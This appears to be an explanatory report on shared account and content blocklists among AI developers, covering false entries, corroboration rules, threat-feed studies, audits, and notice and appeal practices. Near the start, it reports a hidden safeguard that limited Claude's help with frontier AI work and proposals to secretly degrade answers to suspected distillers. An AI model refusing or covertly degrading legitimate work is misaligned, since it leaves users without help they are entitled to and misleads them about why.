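Fortune (2026) reported that AI researchers objected in June to a different kind of restriction, a safeguard that limited Claude Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard deep in a 319-page document about the model, but users could not see when it took effect. The people who do this work include academics and safety researchers as well as Anthropic's competitors, so it is hard to tell from who was affected alone whether Anthropic was acting out of caution or seeking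 a commercial advantage.

Anthropic soon made the safeguard visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that invisible safeguards could be narrower and produce very few false positives, but admitted that choosing them had been "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly go to another model, and software developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Following the three US agencies' later advice to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers would bring back the problem of invisible safeguards.

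Companies can also make copying less effective without accusing anyone. OpenAI already shows users summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and its experiment suggests that this deprives distillers of useful material. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks technology can help solve the problem. Hiding the reasoning prevents honest users from checking it, but it doesn't require a company to decide which users are distillers.

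### Governments that want something blocked

Governments have more power over a list than an outsider or a single member. At the Global Network Initiative's October 2025 discussion, speakers warned that governments were taking more interest in hash databases, through regulation and requests for direct access. The speakers feared that vague legal definitions of terrorism or extremism could turn a safety database into a tool for censorship or surveillance.

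A government can gain influence without controlling the list. The Global Network Initiative's summary mentions the Central Bank of Ireland, a "trusted flagger" under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Platforms must give priority to its reports of illegal content, such as financial scams. This priority is useful if the reports are accurate, but it also gives a public body's mistakes more weight than an ordinary user's complaint. GIFCT's original reliance on the UN sanctions list also gave governments influence.

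The Global Network Initiative's summary gives no example of a government persuading companies to widen a shared hash database. The best examples of governments widening a blocklist come from website blocking. Russia introduced a national blocklist in 2012 for child abuse images and for information about drugs and suicide. In February 2014 the authorities gained the power to block, without a court order, calls for unauthorised protests. The next month they blocked several opposition news sites and the blog of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that blocking three of the news sites had violated freedom of expression.

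A milder case arose in Britain, where the telecoms company BT had built a filter called Cleanfeed to block web pages containing child abuse images. In 2011 film studios persuaded the High Court to order BT to use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The list of child abuse pages did not change, but BT could hardly argue that blocking was impossible because it already had a working filter.

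A shared AI blocklist could attract similar demands. If a government knew that the leading developers could all block an account within minutes, it might ask them to block a journalist or activist, perhaps by calling the person a security threat. If the evidence were secret, the companies might be unable to check it. They also depend on governments for contracts, licences and favourable regulation, so some might find it hard to refuse.

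There is no public evidence that a government has asked AI developers to list a particular critic. The closest case is the US agencies' advisory on distillation, which named foreign companies and urged American ones to share their information, but it was public and anyone could dispute it. The Forum plans to create more channels for exchanging threat information with governments, and governments could use them to send requests as well as warnings.

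The Global Network Initiative's participants wanted database operators to disclose when they accept or reject government requests. The Forum does not say in its published accounts of its agreement whether it has received any such requests.

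## Checking entries before and after they are shared

A mistaken or malicious entry can't harm anyone until it is on a shared list, so the obvious time to stop it is before it is added. Some false entries will get through anyway, so the operator also needs ways to find them later or limit the damage. Much of the evidence on how well such checks work comes from threat-intelligence sharing, in which security companies, governments and other organisations exchange lists, usually called feeds, of internet addresses and file hashes that they have linked to attacks.

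### Knowing who submitted an entry

An operator can verify each contributor's identity and record who submitted each entry. This takes little effort, and it stops outsiders from submitting entries under a false name, as people did with copyright notices to Google. If a contributor proves unreliable, the operator can find everything else it submitted. But a genuine member can still submit bad entries if it is careless, dishonest or misled.

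The organisation that submits an entry may not be the one that saw the abuse. Since 2016 the US cybersecurity agency CISA has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service through which government agencies and private organisations exchange threat information. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, reports that one company supplied 89 percent of the service's public collection in 2024. That company runs a security platform and passes on what its customers contribute. CISA can verify the company's identity and still not know how careful those customers are.

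A contributor of that size is also hard to discipline, because an operator that suspended its largest contributor over errors might lose most of its list. In 2022, a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million entries stopped taking part, and the number of entries in the federal collection fell by 99 percent.

### Sending the evidence with the entry

Recipients can judge an entry better if they know what the contributor saw, when it happened and how confident the contributor is. Of the 17 AIS participants that the DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) consulted, 11 said the entries did not contain enough context to decide what to do, and six had to add information from other sources.

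Two years later, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reported similar answers from eight participants. Some contributors had shared unconfirmed suspicions, which set off false alarms in other organisations' security software. Large agencies could filter out some of the weaker entries, but others lacked the expertise or tools. These groups of participants were small, so their answers show what went wrong but not how often.

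In March 2022 CISA launched a new version of AIS with more fields for context and a better confidence score, but contributors still have to fill in the fields. The auditors found that some federal agencies did not use the markings they had agreed on for an entry's original source and most recent activity. They also found that smaller organisations lacked the staff to submit entries in the required format.

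Requiring evidence would expose invented incidents and discourage contributors from submitting entries based on hunches. It would not expose induced evidence, because the record of the misbehaviour is genuine even though an outsider caused it. Attaching a user's conversation to an entry would also compromise the user's privacy by showing the conversation to five competitors. A short written explanation would reveal less, and an independent reviewer could see the full record if someone disputed the entry.

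Contributors can also make entries more precise. Li and colleagues, who carried out the HADES experiment on email blocklists, suggest listing a domain together with an IP address, so that a recipient can block one abusive domain without blocking everyone else who shares the address. They also suggest that list operators publish how long and how often an address has been listed. An AI developer could similarly list an account only together with a particular payment card. That would protect the abuser's relatives who use the same card, but the abuser could evade the block by changing either the account or the card.

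### Requiring a second report

Under a corroboration rule, an entry takes effect only after several independent contributors support it. Suppose that six members each examine an item, and that each independently reports it with probability *p*. Then

chance of at least two reports = 1 − (1 − *p*)^6 − 6*p*(1 − *p*)^5

The formula subtracts the chance of no reports and the chance of exactly one report from 1. The value of *p* is 0.01 if each member has a 1 percent chance of wrongly reporting an innocent item, and 0.3 if each has a 30 percent chance of noticing a real abuser.

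| Reports needed | Innocent item gets listed | Abuser gets listed | Share of entries that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 88% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.15% | 58% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.002% | 26% | 93% |

Requiring a second report reduces false entries by a factor of 40 but misses about a third of the abusers that one report would have listed. The last column assumes that 1 item in 1,000 is abusive. Even with two reports, most entries would be false, because innocent items so greatly outnumber abusive ones. With three, nearly all the entries would be correct, but the list would miss three abusers in four.

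The rule works much worse against an abuser who uses only a few of the services. An abuser with accounts at just two of the six companies has a 51 percent chance of getting listed if one report is enough and a 9 percent chance if both companies have to report.

### How often real sources agree

Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) measured how much threat feeds overlap in *Reading the Tea Leaves*. They followed 47 feeds of IP addresses, covering six kinds of threat, and eight feeds of malware hashes for nearly eight months. Among addresses listed for scanning, which means probing other computers for weaknesses, 73 percent appeared in only one scanning feed. So did 88 percent of addresses that tried to guess passwords, within the feeds for that category, and more than 97 percent in each of the other four categories. A rule that required two sources would therefore have discarded most of the entries.

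Many of the discarded entries would have been correct. The researchers checked the scanning feeds against a network telescope, a block of over 16 million mostly unused addresses that records incoming traffic. Over three months, the telescope recorded scanning from 85 percent of the addresses in those feeds. If 73 percent of the entries were unique to one feed and only 15 percent were unconfirmed, more than half must have been both unique and genuine. This estimate is rough because the two percentages cover different periods.

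The feeds overlapped so little partly because each covered only a small part of the internet. Together, the scanning feeds listed less than 2 percent of the 20.7 million scanners that the telescope detected. The feeds listed only about 10 percent even of the scanners that probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

A second report may also come too late. *A different cup of TI?*, a study of commercial threat intelligence, found that when two paid feeds listed the same entry, which was rare, the second listed it about a month after the first, on average. That delay matters little for a propaganda film that people keep uploading for years, but it would make a corroboration rule useless against the short-lived accounts behind distillation campaigns.

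AI developers might agree more often than these feeds did, at least about distillers who use several providers at once. Corroboration is therefore most promising for large campaigns. It is least useful for a lone user who asks one company's model for help with a weapon, the case where a missed warning could do the most harm.

The operator can keep an entry that only one member supports but mark it as unconfirmed. Recipients could then use the entry to decide which accounts to review, but could take stronger action only after a second report. The new version of AIS works somewhat like this. CISA can attach an "opinion score" that reflects whether other sources available to it support the entry, and recipients can filter entries by score.

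### When several reports have the same cause

The figures in the table hold only if the members' errors are independent. Suppose each member still has a 1 percent error rate, but half of its errors come from misleading evidence that all six members see. The chance that an innocent item gets listed under the two-report rule then rises from 0.15 to about 0.54 percent. Requiring more reports hardly helps, since the chance would still be 0.5 percent even if all six members had to agree.

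Induced evidence can mislead many providers at once. In the HADES experiment it misled 14 blocklist providers, so the mistake would have passed even a rule that required ten of them to agree.

Members can also defeat the rule on purpose. One dishonest member needs support from at least one of the other five, and will get it about 5 percent of the time if each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly reporting the target. Two dishonest members working together can defeat the rule without anyone else making a mistake. The rule gives some protection against a single malicious contributor, but two members of a group of six could plausibly collude.

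Copying is harder to recognise than collusion. Li, Dunn and colleagues found that 93 percent of the addresses in one small password-guessing feed also appeared in a much larger one, which had listed most of the shared addresses first. The smaller feed may have copied the larger one, or both may have detected the same attackers independently, with the larger one detecting them sooner. Someone who received both feeds could not have told whether the second listing of an address was independent evidence against it.

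Two checks may look different and still fail together. Educated Guesswork gives an extreme example from image matching, in which a program computes a second hash from the first one instead of from the image. The two hashes would look unrelated, but any two different images that wrongly matched on the first would also match on the second. Similarly, two AI developers might write differently worded reports that both rely on the same tip from a security company.

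To reduce copying, the operator can ask members to report before they see one another's reports, and to state whether they observed the abuse themselves. It can then count all reports based on the same tip as one. These measures have a drawback, since sharing is partly meant to tell other companies where to look. A company that finds abuse after such a warning has real evidence of its own, provided it checked its own records rather than deferring to the first company.

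### Protecting the evidence at its source

Induced evidence can survive any number of confirmations, so Li and colleagues' first countermeasures address how blocklist providers collect evidence. Their main concern is that outsiders can recognise the decoy addresses that catch spammers. They recommend that providers configure the decoys' domains like ordinary ones, stop advertising the relay servers that filter customers' mail, and offer those servers only to customers they trust. They also advise against using partner organisations' public domains to collect evidence.

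They also advise caution with decoy domains that closely resemble popular ones, because people can reach them by mistyping an address, as apparently happened at Coremail. Avoiding such domains would prevent honest mistakes without anyone having to detect an attack, but it would also miss some spammers.

The researchers also suggest that providers wait for evidence from several decoys before listing a server. That would protect a sender who mistyped one address, but it is a much weaker defence against an attacker. Li and colleagues confirmed that 140,449 domains led to Spamhaus decoys, so someone who could recognise one decoy might well recognise another.

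AI developers don't have an exact equivalent of a decoy address, but they also need to work out who caused the behaviour they observed. When a model reads a malicious document, the company's logs should distinguish the user's own words from the document's text. A contributor that recorded only "dangerous text in this account" would lose the information that could clear the user.

### Lists of things nobody should block

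An allowlist of well-known harmless items, such as the addresses of popular websites, can stop the most disruptive mistakes. Before sharing a new entry, the operator compares it with the allowlist and holds it back if it matches.

Threat feeds contain enough mistakes to make checking entries worthwhile. Li, Dunn and colleagues compiled the addresses of about 12,000 domains that stayed among the world's 25,000 most popular throughout the study. Of the 47 address feeds, 21 listed at least one of these addresses. The feeds included addresses for GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. Twelve feeds listed addresses that internet standards reserve for special uses and that should never appear on the public internet. A simple automatic check would catch this error.

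The malware feeds also included harmless files. On ThreatExchange, the Meta platform that Lantern's participants also use, contributors had shared about 944,000 malware hashes during the study. More than 1,000 of them, about 0.1 percent, belonged to known legitimate software. Across all the malware feeds, such files included versions of Microsoft Office and the Windows calculator. The researchers suggest that malware may have hidden inside a running program and that users blamed the program. Although the share on ThreatExchange was small, a company that blocked a common Windows file could disrupt a very large number of computers.

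Private participants in AIS also received warnings about items in the public feed that later proved to be "known good", so CISA improved its allowlist to stop the service from distributing such items. The DHS Office of Inspector General does not report how many mistakes the improved list prevented.

Allowlists mostly protect well-known organizations, so one will include GitHub's address but probably not a small charity's. Li and colleagues recommend that email blocklist providers use records of past mail to build more comprehensive allowlists, which would help senders with a long history more than new ones. Allowlists can also protect abusers, because large content delivery networks, which store and deliver copies of other companies' websites, serve malicious and harmless sites from the same addresses. Li, Dunn and colleagues treated blocklist entries for these addresses as unusable even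 if they were accurate, because blocking one address could cut off many unrelated websites.

For prompts, the equivalent would be a collection of legitimate requests that resemble abuse. Before admitting a new pattern, the operator could test it against questions from toxicology exams, security courses and content moderation guides. A pattern that matched many of them would need to be narrowed. People who work in these fields would have to supply the requests, because an engineer without that experience may not know what a legitimate toxicology question looks like.

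### Verified access for security and biology users

AI developers can also put people on an allowlist, as Anthropic does with its verification programmes for security and life science professionals. The company checks who a user is and what work they do, rather than trying to infer their purpose from a prompt, and then permits requests it would refuse from unverified users.

Such programmes help with the users for whom flags are least informative. Suppose a matcher catches 90 percent of abuse but wrongly flags 10 percent of an approved biologist's conversations because her ordinary work involves pathogens. If 1 in 10,000 of such conversations is abusive, only about 1 flag in 1,100 will be correct. The company would learn almost nothing from a flag on her account and should not share it unless a reviewer has found other evidence of abuse.

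Verification can't show what an approved person will do later, and an outsider may steal an approved account. The process also favours people with an employer who can vouch for them. An independent security researcher or a scientist at a small foreign university may do the same work but find it harder to prove. Applicants also have to give the company more personal information than ordinary customers do.

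Developers could recognise one another's approvals, so that a researcher verified by one company would not look like an attacker to another. But a fraudulent approval could then spread in the same way as a false blocklist entry, giving an abuser access to dangerous capabilities at several companies. It would be safer for a company to learn of another's approval only when a user matches a blocklist entry, and to treat the approval as a reason for human review before any block.

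### Trial periods and expiry dates

Recording what an entry matches before using it to block anything is a good way for a recipient to find entries that are too broad. If a phrase occurs in 1 innocent conversation in 10,000, a company with 10 million conversations a day will record about 1,000 wrong matches on the first day, and a reviewer who reads 50 of them will probably see the problem.

A trial is much less likely to expose a false entry that identifies only one person. If the entry is a student's email address, the recipient may record a single match. That looks the same as a match with a real abuser, so a reviewer would have to examine what the student did on the service.

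Real abusers can continue while a company trials an entry, which is unacceptable for something like a live-streamed killing. The company can avoid most of this delay by testing the entry on last week's traffic, if it has kept that traffic and may lawfully search it. It would know within hours roughly how many users the entry would affect. For urgent entries, the company could block immediately and run this test at the same time.

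An expiry date limits the harm from a false entry even if nobody discovers the mistake. Feeds differ greatly in how they use expiry dates. Among the scanning and malware feeds that Li, Dunn and colleagues studied, one kept each address for 90 days and another for 30. A third feed kept over 99 percent of its addresses for the whole study. Some feeds only announced new entries and gave no expiry date, so each recipient had to decide how long to treat an entry as valid.

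Resubmitting old entries can cancel the benefit of expiring them. One feed of password-guessing addresses republished all its earlier entries at the end of every month. Anyone who expired each entry 30 days after its latest appearance would have kept most of the old ones almost permanently, even if nobody had seen new abuse. An operator should therefore renew an entry only when a contributor reports a new observation, and should record the date of the latest observation.

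How long an entry should stay listed depends on what it identifies. A malicious file doesn't become harmless, so its hash can stay listed for a long time if it was correct when added. An internet address may soon be reassigned to someone else. A jailbreak may stop working after a developer updates its model, and the people who still paste it into a chatbot are increasingly likely to be students and researchers. If an entry expires too soon, though, an abuser can wait for it to lapse and then resume.

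### Random audits

In a random audit, the operator has someone compare randomly chosen entries with the original evidence. If 1 percent of a list is false, a sample of 300 entries has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false entry. The sample also gives an estimate of the error rate. GIFCT's feedback on 2 percent of its hashes can't provide that estimate, and neither can its sampling figures, which are unpublished.

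Audits are much better at measuring how often careless errors occur than at catching a targeted attack. If someone has poisoned one entry on a list of 10,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including it. The operator can improve the odds by separately checking entries that affect the most users, name a competitor or journalist, or lead to permanent bans.

Each contributor's entries also need a separate sample. When one contributor supplies 89 percent of a list, as in the AIS public collection, a random sample of 300 entries will include about 267 from that contributor and 33 from everyone else. Such a sample could easily fail to show that half of a small contributor's entries were wrong.

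The auditor then has to decide which entries are wrong, which is often difficult. Li, Dunn and colleagues knew of no large-scale method for determining which addresses belonged in a feed. They looked up a random sample of 80,000 malware hashes from ThreatExchange on the virus-scanning website VirusTotal. About half of the hashes belonged to files that no scanner flagged as malicious. Many of these entries may have been false, but the researchers suggest that the files may instead have been threats aimed specifically at Facebook users, which antivirus companies would have had less reason to look for. An auditor would need the contributor's evidence to tell which explanation is right.

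Auditors also need basic records. In their 2022 review, the US auditors could not confirm how many entries AIS had shared, because the agency gave them incomplete and contradictory documentation. CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases and had to ask a contractor to count the entries. An operator can't calculate its list's error rate without a reliable count of the entries.

Running AIS costs about $1 million a month, or a little over a dollar for each of the roughly 10 million entries it shared in 2024. Careful human review of every entry would cost many times that. As far as outsiders can tell, AI developers exchange far fewer entries, so they could probably afford to review every one that might get someone banned and audit a random sample of the rest.

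### Records of contributors' mistakes

The operator can use audit results to record how often each contributor's entries are wrong. Recipients might then act quickly on entries from contributors with good records and review every entry from those with poor ones. Publishing the records would also give contributors a reason to check their entries before submitting them.

A contributor's accuracy record has to be based on audits, not on how many entries it withdraws. Otherwise, a company that finds and corrects its own mistakes will appear less reliable than one that never looks for them. Small contributors are hard to judge even with audits, because a company with no mistakes in 20 audited entries could still plausibly be wrong about one entry in seven. A member that wanted to harm a particular person could also submit accurate entries for years first, so a good record should not exempt a serious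 accusation from review.

A sudden change in a member's behaviour may reveal more than an average. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's 2025 discussion suggested that operators of shared databases automatically flag anomalous behaviour, prevent bulk downloads and require human review of high-risk signals. If a member that normally submits ten entries a week suddenly submits 5,000, the operator could hold back the batch. This might delay genuine warnings in an emergency, so someone has to be available to release them.

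Recipients don't necessarily demand better quality. *A different cup of TI?* reports interviews with 14 security professionals who used paid threat intelligence. They judged it mostly by informal rules of thumb, and cared more about saving their analysts' time than about detecting as many threats as possible. An error record would therefore have to be simple enough to use without extra work, for instance through a setting that flags for review every entry from contributors below a certain standard.

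### Letting outsiders check a secret list

All of these checks require people outside the organisation to trust whoever runs them. The operator can't publish the list, since abusers would learn what to avoid and an innocent person's name might be on it. Cryptography partly solves this by letting an operator prove certain facts about a list without revealing the entries.

Apple's abandoned 2021 plan to look for child sexual abuse material in iCloud photos relied on hashes that Apple could not check, because it could not legally hold the images. Apple explicitly assumed that a child safety organisation might supply a hash of an innocent image, by mistake or because a government had forced it to. It therefore planned to use only hashes that at least two such organisations, in countries under different governments, had independently supplied, so that no government could add an image through its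 own country's organisations alone.

Apple also planned to let people confirm that it had followed this rule. It would encrypt the list, include it in the operating system and publish a root hash, which is a short code computed from the whole list. Changing one entry would change the code. Users could compare the published code with the one on their phones to check that they had not received a different list. An independent auditor could visit Apple and confirm that the list contained only the hashes the organisations had in common, without seeing the images or the unencrypted hashes.

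The audit would have proved that Apple had added nothing and that everyone had the same list, but not that any image on the list showed child abuse. Apple relied on its human reviewers to check that. If one organisation had copied its hashes from another, or if both had accepted the same mislabelled image, the two lists would have agreed and the audit would still have succeeded.

The design also had practical drawbacks. Apple would have left out every correct hash that only one country's organisations knew about. It promised to update the list only with the operating system, which would have kept it from secretly changing the list for one person. But a false entry would then have stayed on people's phones until they installed the next version.

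Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, developed cryptographic methods that would give the public three further assurances about systems like Apple's:

- **Approval by outside groups.** The operator can prove that particular organisations have approved the set of hashes in use.
- **Absence of lawful material.** The operator can prove that a particular lawful image is not on the list, without revealing what is.
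- **Notice of false matches.** Users eventually find out if the system has wrongly matched one of their images.

The researchers describe the methods as efficient and compatible with existing systems. A newspaper worried about censorship could ask for proof that a well-known protest photograph was not on the list. With Apple's plan alone, it would have had to trust the child safety organisations. But the proof covers only images that someone thinks to ask about, and a person whose holiday photo was on the list by mistake would have no reason to ask. The operator also could not answer everyone's questions, because abusers would want to know which of their images it had missed.

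Approval by outside groups is likewise only as reliable as their examination of the material. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't fully settle whether the public should trust the hashes or the software that uses them.

AI developers could adapt some of these methods. They could publish a daily root hash of a shared blocklist, so that nobody could later deny that an entry had existed or quietly change its date. An outside auditor could use the hash to confirm that the developers had applied their corroboration rule. A university might get proof that its network address was not listed. For prompts and accounts, however, the main question is usually whether the user did anything wrong, and proof of what a list contains cannot establish that.

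## Notice, appeal and removal

Someone who loses access because of a false entry often knows things that no audit would uncover, such as that a relative uses the same payment card. To use that knowledge, they need notice that a shared entry contributed to the block, because otherwise they may spend weeks arguing with a company that didn't make the mistake. They also need a way to contest the entry with someone who can examine the evidence. If they are right, someone has to remove the entry at its source, and every recipient has to learn of the removal and delete its own copy.

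US credit-reporting law comes closest to providing all four. AI developers' published procedures mainly let a user ask one company to reconsider its own decision.

### Getting off an email blocklist

Email senders often learn about a listing quickly because many bounce notices name the blocklist. But Li and colleagues, who carried out the HADES experiment, found a notice that read only "Listed in Many RBLs" (RBL is another term for a blocklist). A sender who receives such a notice has to look up its address on one list after another.

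Most of the 29 surveyed providers delete entries automatically. Spamhaus removed the researchers' test addresses after seven days and their domains after 14, while Brukalai took 30 days. Spamcop was the only provider with a cycle shorter than a week, and it repeatedly removed and relisted the addresses over three days. The researchers had to ask S5h for removal.

A week without working email can seriously harm a business, so most providers also accept requests for early removal. The sender typically has to prove that it owns the address or domain and explain the abuse. A company with an infected computer can do that once it has found the infection. An innocent company has no abuse to explain, and it may not know what happened if an outsider caused its server to email a decoy address.

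Six providers make early removal difficult. Justspam has its rule about other lists, and Gbudb doesn't offer early removal at all. Uceprotect, Spfbl and Backscatterer charge fees of up to $500. Lewis and Sergeant's 2012 guidelines forbid such fees because they look like extortion, and a provider that charges them also earns money from its own mistakes. S5h accepts requests only from the listed address. This stops spammers from delisting other people's servers that they have misused, but it also shuts out customers of email hosting companies, who don't control the server they share.

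Email blocklists are best at getting removals to recipients. Mail servers usually look up an address when a message arrives, so they stop rejecting the sender soon after the provider deletes the entry, without being notified. AI developers that exchange files or reports don't have this advantage, because each company may keep its own copy. Even in email, deleting an entry doesn't reverse every consequence. If a registry has taken the sender's domain offline because of the entry, the owner still has to persuade the registry to restore it.

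### Suing the operator

A sender that can't get an entry removed may sue. In the best-known case, e360 Insight, a Chicago email marketing company, sued Spamhaus in 2006 after Spamhaus had repeatedly listed its addresses. According to Justia's *e360 Insight, Inc. v. Spamhaus Project* (2011), e360 claimed defamation and interference with its existing contracts and future business. Spamhaus, based in Britain, at first defended itself but then withdrew its answer and accepted a default judgment. The district court awarded e360 $11,715,000, which was eventually reduced to three dollars.

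In 2007 the court of appeals upheld e360's default judgment against Spamhaus but threw out the damages and injunction. FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007) explains that an affidavit from e360 was not enough to establish its losses with "reasonable certainty". Back in the district court, e360 claimed $122 million in losses in an exhibit, then asked for $30 million in its closing argument. *Judge Kocoras Cuts Down $11MM Award Against Spamhaus to $27,000*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the judge awarded $27,002 and refused an injunction.

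In 2011 the appeals court reduced the award to one dollar for each of the three claims. A later post on the blog, *Seventh Circuit Awards e360 a Whopping $3 in Damages Against Spamhaus*, explains that e360 had shown how much revenue it lost on three contracts but not how much of that revenue would have been profit.

Because Spamhaus defaulted, the courts never decided whether its entries were accurate, though Spamhaus (2011) has always maintained that e360 sent spam. The award was small partly because e360 handled its evidence badly, so a better-prepared company might recover more. But a list operator that defended itself properly might pay nothing. According to Goldman's blog, Spamhaus could have relied on Section 230, the immunity law that was also at issue in the dispute between Enigma and Malwarebytes.

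The case is still discouraging for anyone who wants to get off a list. e360 won on liability by default, but after five years it had neither a removal order nor meaningful compensation, and it had gone out of business. Someone wrongly locked out of a chatbot would usually find it even harder to prove a financial loss, because they would have no cancelled contracts to show a judge.

### Winning an appeal while the entry stays

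An appeal can succeed without correcting the list, as happened with a cartoon on Facebook. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a user in Colombia posted a drawing that resembled the national police crest but showed three officers beating someone on the ground. Meta, Facebook's parent company, removed the post sixteen months later because the drawing matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank, one of the company's internal collections of hashes. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to the bank for criminal organisations.

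The case reached the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions and can overrule them. The Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that 215 users had appealed against removals of the same image and that 210 of them (98 percent) had won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank and kept removing it from other people's posts.

This was possible because appeal reviewers judged individual posts, and restoring a post didn't change the entry in the bank. Meta's system for finding entries with many successful appeals did alert an engineering team. But a month later, when the Board raised the case, nobody had reviewed the entry. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for checking it.

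The user whose case the Board heard had lost their appeal to Meta, although other users had won appeals over an identical picture. Meta's reviewer decided that the cartoon broke the rule against inciting violence, not the one on dangerous organisations. Meta later admitted that both the removal and the rejection of the appeal were wrong.

Once the Board took up the case, Meta restored all the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties users had received for them. This also helped people who had never appealed. There may have been many, but Meta did not allow the Board to publish the total number of removals.

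Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image went into this bank. Either both made the same mistake or the rule failed in some other way.

In Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, the company said it expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This pauses an entry for review once a small number of appeals against it have succeeded, provided they make up a large enough share of all appeals against it. For some established banks, Meta said its staff already picked out items with a high rate of appeals within 48 hours. It rejected the Board's recommendation to publish each bank's error rate because a later step may correct an earlier mistake, and the figures could confuse people without that context.

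A circuit breaker suits images that many people share. If an entry contains one student's email address, only that student will ever appeal, so the number of appeals will never get high enough to trip the breaker. When an entry identifies a person, a single successful appeal should trigger a review of the entry itself. On a shared list, the company that hears the appeal may not be the one that wrote the entry, so it also has to send the result to the contributor.

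### How AI developers handle appeals

OpenAI says it uses blocklists, along with classifiers, hash-matching and human review, to find violations of its rules. It does not disclose whether any blocklist entries come from other companies. According to its *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, OpenAI "may notify" users of the details and reasons when it acts against them, and "may reassess" the decision if they appeal. It promises only to reverse the action if the appeal succeeds.

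A user who has lost an OpenAI account can appeal through a link in the notification email or through an online form, for which OpenAI requests a user ID and an organisation ID. Someone who could not open an account because of a shared blocklist entry may have neither. In Britain, OpenAI aims to finish reviewing appeals within 10 business days, though complex cases may take longer.

In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI said that it generally let users appeal account terminations and that a person reviewed these appeals. Some users doubt that this still happens. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user complained of an automated rejection. Support suggested appealing again but could not say how long that would take. The complaint is unverified, and an automated email can also follow a human decision.

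Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* states that when Google confirms a violation, it notifies the user in the product or by email and includes a link for appeals. Its practice did not always match this policy. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in February that Google had cut off subscribers to a $250-a-month plan who had connected their accounts to OpenClaw, an outside tool for running AI agents. They received messages about policy violations but no warning emails.

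Google soon agreed to lift the bans. When peng_hyunji asked on its developer forum how to get an account reviewed, in *Seeking guidance on account reinstatement after unauthorized OAuth usage (OpenClaw)*, the reply announced a "system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts". These users had apparently broken Google's terms, so the episode is not evidence of false entries. But it shows that a company can restore everyone affected by a decision without waiting for individual appeals. Meta failed to do this with the cartoon until the Oversight Board stepped in.

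Anthropic publishes the most useful figures. The latest ones come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, which it updated in July 2026.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
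| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and reversed about 25 times as many bans. It published these figures without explaining the increase. The periods may not be fully comparable, because in August 2025 Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy, while its current description also covers its terms of service and its rules on which countries may use Claude.

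OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives worldwide figures for government data requests and child safety reports, but no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI reports on complaints in the European Union in separate data files. Google's policy gives no figures.

None of the three companies promises in its published procedures to tell a user when another company's information contributed to a ban, or to tell other companies when it reverses a ban. If five companies banned an innocent person because of one entry, that person might have to appeal to each of them. Even with an 80 percent chance of winning each appeal, they would have only a 33 percent chance of winning all five. If they did win all five, they could still lose an account again because the original entry was still on the list.

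### Why few reversals don't mean few mistakes

Anthropic reversed only about 0.4 percent of the bans it imposed in the first half of 2026. It would be wrong to conclude that the other 99.6 percent were correct, because a mistaken ban appears among the reversals only if the user appeals and the reviewer recognises the mistake. If *a* is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *s* is the share of those appeals that succeed, then

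wrongly banned accounts = reversals / (*a* × *s*)

Anthropic's 42,000 reversals are compatible with very different numbers of mistakes:

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongly banned accounts | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 840,000 | 7.4% |

The percentages in the first two columns are illustrative, since nobody outside Anthropic can measure them. About one in 29 bans led to an appeal. Wrongly banned users probably appeal more often than that, because many of the other banned accounts belong to people who run thousands of fake accounts and open new ones instead of appealing. But some innocent people will give up, miss the email or switch to a competitor.

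The calculation also assumes that every reversal corrected a mistake. Anthropic may have restored some accounts whose owners had broken a rule and agreed to stop. If so, the table overstates the number of wrongful bans.

The share of appeals that succeed is also a poor measure of accuracy. It may have risen in 2026 because Anthropic made more mistakes, its reviewers became better at recognising them, or more innocent people appealed. Social media platforms and other online services in the EU reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed internally by February 2026, according to the European Commission. That is almost three times Anthropic's latest rate, but many of those decisions concerned a single post, which is easier to judge than months of account activity.

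Users also can't appeal restrictions they don't notice, such as deliberately worse answers for suspected distillers. To estimate its error rate, a company needs to audit a random sample of restrictions, including ones nobody has contested.

### What credit-reporting law requires

Credit bureaus collect information about people's debts from lenders and sell reports to other lenders, so one lender's mistake can affect a person's applications elsewhere. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people rights at each stage.

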